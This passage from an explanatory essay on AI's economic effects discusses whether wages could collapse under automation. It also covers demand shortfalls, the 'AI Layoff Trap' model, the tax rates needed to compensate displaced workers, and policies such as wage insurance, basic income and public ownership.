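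She is so poor because she has no land. Barnett thinks competition for land is the main way wages could fall that far. If land earns 10% of income and its supply is fixed, multiplying both workers (counting AI) and machines by a thousand would halve the wage unless technology improved. If AI grew 2.5-fold a year, it would multiply a thousandfold in seven and a half years. Over that period, technology would have to raise productivity by almost 10% a year to keep wages level, assuming AI already did most of the work and its equipment grew as fast.

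Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years but not forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These estimates don't come from the model, and the 20-year one depends on AI multiplying faster than the factories, roads and other equipment it would need.

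Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He argues that AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, but workers who own none of those resources could be worse off.

### Would people still pay for people?

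Some work may be valuable only because a person does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, raises the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see.

This demand could support wages even if it made up a small share of spending. Suppose workers receive 60% of income today, and that after AGI, people spend 10% of their income on services they want only from a person. If workers received all of that and nothing else, average pay would match today's if output per worker were six times as high, and would be two thirds above today's if it were ten times as high.

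Work that people always insisted a human do would be a bottleneck that AI could never take over, and Restrepo's assumptions rule this out. He argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human. An AI therapist that worked as well as the best human ones, knew its patient perfectly and never tired might persuade most people who now insist on a human. He also doubts that cultural work could be essential to growth, and thinks that even if it were, it would raise wages for only a few people.

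That last objection applies better to singers and footballers, whose audiences can number millions, than to carers, who can look after only a few people each. Care is therefore more likely than entertainment to keep large numbers of people in well-paid work. But there may not be enough demand for human carers. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares the remaining jobs to horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

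Societies could also decide to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. But rules that reserve jobs for people become harder to defend as AI improves. For example, defendants might demand AI judges if they were clearly fairer than human ones.

### What would tell the models apart?

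| | Korinek and Suh | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| What limits automation | The complexity of tasks that machines can do | The compute available, once AGI exists |
| Cost of replacing a person | The same in every task that machines can do | Different for each kind of work |
| Growth of capital or compute | Depends on how much people save | Continues without limit |
| Wage after full automation | What a unit of capital earns | What the compute needed for the same work earns |
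| Compared with | An economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks | An economy with no compute |

The economy is still far from the one Restrepo describes, in which output grows as fast as compute after AGI. AI computing capacity is multiplying every year while US output per hour grows by 2% to 3%, so people must still be doing essential work that AI can't. If output growth sped up along with compute while pay stopped responding to investment in compute, that would be a clear sign of change.

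Prices would help show which kind of transition is under way. High rents for chips and firms rationing their use of AI would suggest that compute is scarce and wages will change gradually. Idle chips and sudden drops in pay after a new model's release would suggest that the limit is what AI can do. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing capacity in 2026 suggests that compute is scarce, but Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest that ability is also a limit. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit AI on some tasks and ability to limit it on others.

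To tell who is winning Korinek and Suh's race, economists would need to compare how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking with how fast capital is growing. Rising pay in jobs that AI can't do wouldn't show that workers were winning, because both their model and the one in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* can produce it shortly before wages collapse. In the Anthropic paper's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and pay grows faster than it would without AI in every occupation outside cognitive work.

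The share of income that goes to owners of land, energy and minerals would help test the pessimistic versions of both models. If that share stays small as AI spreads, scarce resources are probably not yet holding wages down. If it rises for years, Barnett's argument and the fixed-resource scenario of Korinek and Suh become more plausible, and Restrepo's guarantee about average pay becomes less reliable.

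## If wages fell, could taxes and ownership keep up people's incomes?

Even if AI drove wages down, people could live well as long as the income it created reached them in some other way, such as through benefits or shares. But that income might never exist, because firms can't sell much to people who have no money.

### Who would buy the output?

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on AI and demand, describes a hypothetical island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts, and 10 people own the capital. If machines did the workers' jobs, the workers would have nothing to buy food with, and the 10 owners could eat only a limited amount of fish.

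Output always creates an equal amount of income, because everything a buyer pays becomes someone's wages, profit, interest, rent or taxes. Albrecht makes this point in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply to a widely read story in which AI's output never reaches the rest of the economy. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, owners of capital would receive those ten percentage points. They would spend some of that income, and their savings would finance investment such as data centres.

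This is true, but it is equally true in a slump. Suppose output is 100. Workers receive 60 and spend it all, owners receive 40 and spend half, and firms invest 20, so total spending is also 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 50%. At an output of 100, workers would now spend 50, owners 25 and firms 20, a total of 95. Firms can't sell everything, so they produce less, which lowers incomes and spending again. Output stops falling at 80. Workers then receive 40, a third less than before, and half of that loss comes from the slump.

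Output would return to 100 if firms invested 25 instead of 20, if the government borrowed 5 and spent it, or if the government taxed owners 10 and gave the money to workers. The transfer has to be twice the gap because owners would have spent half of that money anyway.

Central banks can also close the gap by making it cheaper to borrow and invest. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend all they earn and the rich save more as they get richer. If the central bank doesn't react to automation, the economy can fall into a slump. If it keeps everyone employed, firms invest heavily in the new technology and output booms. Workers eventually consume more than before, because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share of it.

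The central bank faces two limits. In the first years, full employment requires lower real wages, but employers avoid cutting pay, so prices have to rise instead. Later, workers may spend so little that the economy needs an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Although they don't predict a slump, Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to hire and leaves them with more to spend.

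Spending in the United States showed little sign of falling short in 2026, when firms' prices were rising by 4.7% a year. The economist MacDonell, quoted on the stock-market website Finviz, argues that the Federal Reserve still has room to cut interest rates if spending weakens. But Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks high share prices have supported spending even more than AI investment has, and he considers both fragile.

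### When one firm's layoffs cut another firm's sales

When a firm replaces its workers, those workers have less to spend at other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that this leads firms to automate too much, even when they can all see the damage.

In an example based on the paper's illustrative values, a firm pays a person $100 to do a task that AI can do for $30, so automating it saves the firm $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost pay from other sources and is left $70 short. The worker would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses $5 and its six rivals together lose $30.

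Each additional task costs more to hand over to AI. A firm acting alone keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. With the paper's values, it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all $35 of their combined lost sales and stop at 35%. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales anyway. Workers and owners both end up worse off than if every firm had stopped at 35%.

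The result depends heavily on what owners do with their profits. The main version of the model assumes they spend nothing in the industry, the kind of assumption Albrecht objects to. If they spent half of each $70 saving there, they would replace the whole $35, before counting the cost of integrating AI. The paper finds that, for plausible values, owners' spending would narrow the gap between 65% and 35% but not close it. It also argues that a model with several industries would show larger losses, since layoffs in one reduce sales in the others. But owners' spending would also reach other industries, and the model has no central bank to encourage investment.

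The paper describes a vulnerability to this trap and doesn't claim that the economy is already in it. The sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, but in 2026 US corporate profits rose to a record share of income and layoffs stayed low.

### How large would the taxes have to be?

Jackson and Kanik work out how much the winners from AI would have to pay to keep the workers it replaces at their old level of consumption, and how much they would have to pay to share the gains equally.

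As in the monopoly example, there are equal numbers of builders and substitutable workers, only builders can make AI, and each group earns 50 before AI. If A is the number of hours of substitutable work that AI can do for each hour a builder spends making it, the paper's equations give:

substitutable workers' pay = 50 ÷ √A

builders' pay = 50 × √A

tax rate on builders that restores substitutable workers' old pay = 1/√A − 1/A

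tax rate on builders that shares output equally = (A − 1) ÷ 2A

| A | Substitutable workers' pay before transfers | Builders' pay before tax | Tax to restore old pay | Tax to share equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35 | 71 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 17 | 150 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 16% | 48% |

As AI improves, the tax rate needed to restore substitutable workers' old pay rises at first and then falls, because those workers can never lose more than 50 while builders' pay keeps growing. A government that promised to share output equally would have to keep raising the rate, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening.

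If one company controlled AI, the government could tax its profit instead. The whole profit would cover about 37% of substitutable workers' loss at A = 2, about 77% at A = 4, and all of it from about A = 5.9. Profit is the markup on each unit of AI times the number of units sold, and both are tiny at first, while the fall in pay affects every substitutable worker at once. Until profits grew enough to cover the loss, the government would also have to tax builders.

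These rates are based on the assumption that people work the same hours whatever the tax. In practice, a 48% tax might lead some engineers to work less or move abroad, which would make AI more expensive and reduce the tax revenue. A tax on engineers' pay alone would also leave untaxed any gains that went to the owners of scarce inputs such as chips.

### Governments that live off wages

Rich countries get most of their tax revenue from work (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *Public finance in the age of AI*). If income moves from wages to profits, revenue may grow more slowly than the economy just as more people need help.

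Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, assume that the US federal government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income that AI creates. It collects an average of 25.9% of the income of the richest fifth of households. At these rates, if income worth 5% of GDP moved from those households' salaries to capital, the government would lose revenue worth about 0.5% of GDP a year. It would lose less if the displaced workers were low earners, who pay little income tax.

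A growing economy could still leave the budget in better shape. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, GDP is 35% higher after 30 years than it would be without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP, compared with 94% if the extra income were a mix of salaries and capital income. But these figures depend on much of government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and they include no new support for people who lose their jobs.

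Korinek and Lockwood propose changing taxes in two stages. In the first, people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption. Owners would pay this tax when they spend their income, whatever its source, and it wouldn't discourage them from saving. An equal payment to everyone would make it progressive. With a 20% tax and an $8,000 payment, a household that spends $30,000 before tax gains $2,000, and one that spends $200,000 loses $32,000. But owners pay no tax on what they save until they spend it, and heavy saving by owners can also cause the spending gap.

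The second stage is much more speculative. AI systems would own resources and use a growing share of them for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then tax the systems' capital directly, taking some each year for people and leaving the rest to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that consumers buy but exempt business use during the first stage, because taxing the tools of production makes the economy produce less. They would also tax economic rents heavily. If an investor needs $105 back to put $100 into a project and gets $150, the extra $45 is rent, and taxing it wouldn't have stopped the investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age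 of AI*, which adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

### What each policy would pay for

| Policy | Who would benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | People who take a worse-paid job after a layoff | Leaves out people whom firms never hired |
| Basic income | Everyone | Very expensive for the help it gives each person |
| Higher taxes on capital and profits | Whoever receives the revenue | Investment may fall or move abroad |
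| Taxes on AI use | Whoever receives the revenue | Raise little now and discourage useful AI |
| Public or widely held shares | Everyone with a stake | Somebody has to pay for the shares |
| Steering AI towards tools that help workers | People whose skills become more valuable | Fails if AI can do nearly everything |

**Wage insurance** tops up the pay of people who lose a job and find a worse-paid one. A US programme for workers hurt by international trade paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone who went from $52,000 to $40,000 would have received $6,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligible people were more likely to find work but earned about the same in the long run as people who weren't eligible. The programme is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

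Under a similar scheme for AI, it would be hard to prove that AI caused each layoff. The scheme would also miss most of the people affected so far. The payroll records show firms hiring fewer young workers, and someone who was never hired has no old salary to insure. Training could help this group, but results vary widely. The best US programmes screen applicants and train them for industries with local worker shortages.

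A **basic income** would reach people who were never hired. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If it replaced existing benefits, middle-income households would get more of the money and the poor would get less. It also wouldn't give people work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% thought guaranteed public jobs were the best way to provide income if robots did nearly all paid work, and 31% chose a monthly payment.

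**Taxes on capital and profits** could raise a lot of revenue if owners received most of the gains from AI, especially if a few companies came to dominate the market. But a country that raises them alone may lose investment to other countries. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment also keeps wages up as automation spreads, so a badly designed tax could hurt the workers it is meant to help. Taxing only economic rents would avoid this problem, but governments find it hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risks.

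**Taxes on AI use** have a small base for now. A 20% tax on the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in mid-2026 would raise $20 billion, or about $60 per American. That is less than half a percent of what the basic income would cost. Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, would reduce the revenue further.

**Ownership** would let workers replace lost pay with dividends. Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 54% and output doesn't grow. Capital's share rises to 46%, but perhaps 15% of output goes on replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves 31%. To recover the lost 6% of output, workers would need about a fifth of that remainder, so they would have to acquire about a fifth of the economy's capital on top of what they already own. Shares in AI companies alone wouldn't be enough, because most of the gains seem to go to the firms and people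 who use AI. Wealth is also very concentrated. According to Barr, the richest 0.1% of US households hold 15% of it.

A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could hold the shares for everyone. If the government borrowed to buy them, it would profit only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. If it waited for AI companies to list on the stock market, it could miss much of their growth. Some proposals would make AI companies pay a one-off tax in shares, but the government would have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

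The government could instead give people shares in individual accounts, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. People could sell the shares early or invest badly unless the accounts had strict rules. AI companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, but such promises are voluntary. Ownership's main advantage is that it adjusts automatically, because the shares pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy. Dynan and colleagues add that a future government would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax.

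**Steering AI** could raise pay itself. A government could, for example, fund tools that help mechanics diagnose rare faults, or tax technology that only replaces people. It could also make workers cheaper to hire. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. If AI limits what an employer will pay for a claims handler to $20 an hour, including tax, she could take home about $3 an hour more without those taxes. But they pay for Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans, so the government would need to find the money elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood warn that once AI can do nearly all work, steering it towards helping workers no longer does much to raise pay.

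### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have said that taxes should help spread the gains from AI. According to Jackson and Kanik, OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments rely more on revenue from capital. Its examples were higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and possibly a targeted tax on lasting returns from AI. Amodei said in 2025 that the answer would "involve taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies in particular. According to Dynan and colleagues, he told billionaires in 2026 that if they didn't support a good version of progressive taxation, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

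OpenAI and Anthropic would pay some of these taxes, but they also have an interest in which taxes governments choose. A profit tax costs a company little while it makes losses or thin profits, as both did in 2026, whereas a tax on tokens would raise their customers' costs at once. Both companies also benefit greatly from public support for AI, because they need permission to build data centres and sell ever more capable systems. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and independent economists recommend some of the same taxes.

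*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that taxes on profits or capital income wouldn't slow automation. If the government takes a quarter of a firm's profit, the most profitable number of layoffs is still the most profitable after tax. A basic income also leaves the decision unchanged, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. In the paper's example of seven firms, automation would fall only from 65% of tasks to about 61% even if workers owned all the shares. The paper proposes taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that rivals lose as a result. In the example, that tax is $30 per task and would bring automation down to 35%.

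A basic-income campaigner, writing in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, calls the paper's core idea good but disputes its conclusion about basic income. The paper says its result doesn't apply to every design and that a basic income would still raise living standards.

Jackson and Kanik disagree with the paper about the tax itself. In their model, firms don't automate too much, so a tax on AI would reduce the output available for the government to share out. The two models differ mainly on whether lost wages reduce total spending. If central banks and governments can make up for the lost spending, the case for taxing each automated task becomes much weaker. The tax would also be hard to run, since officials would have to count the tasks each firm had automated, and firms could move the work to a country without the tax.
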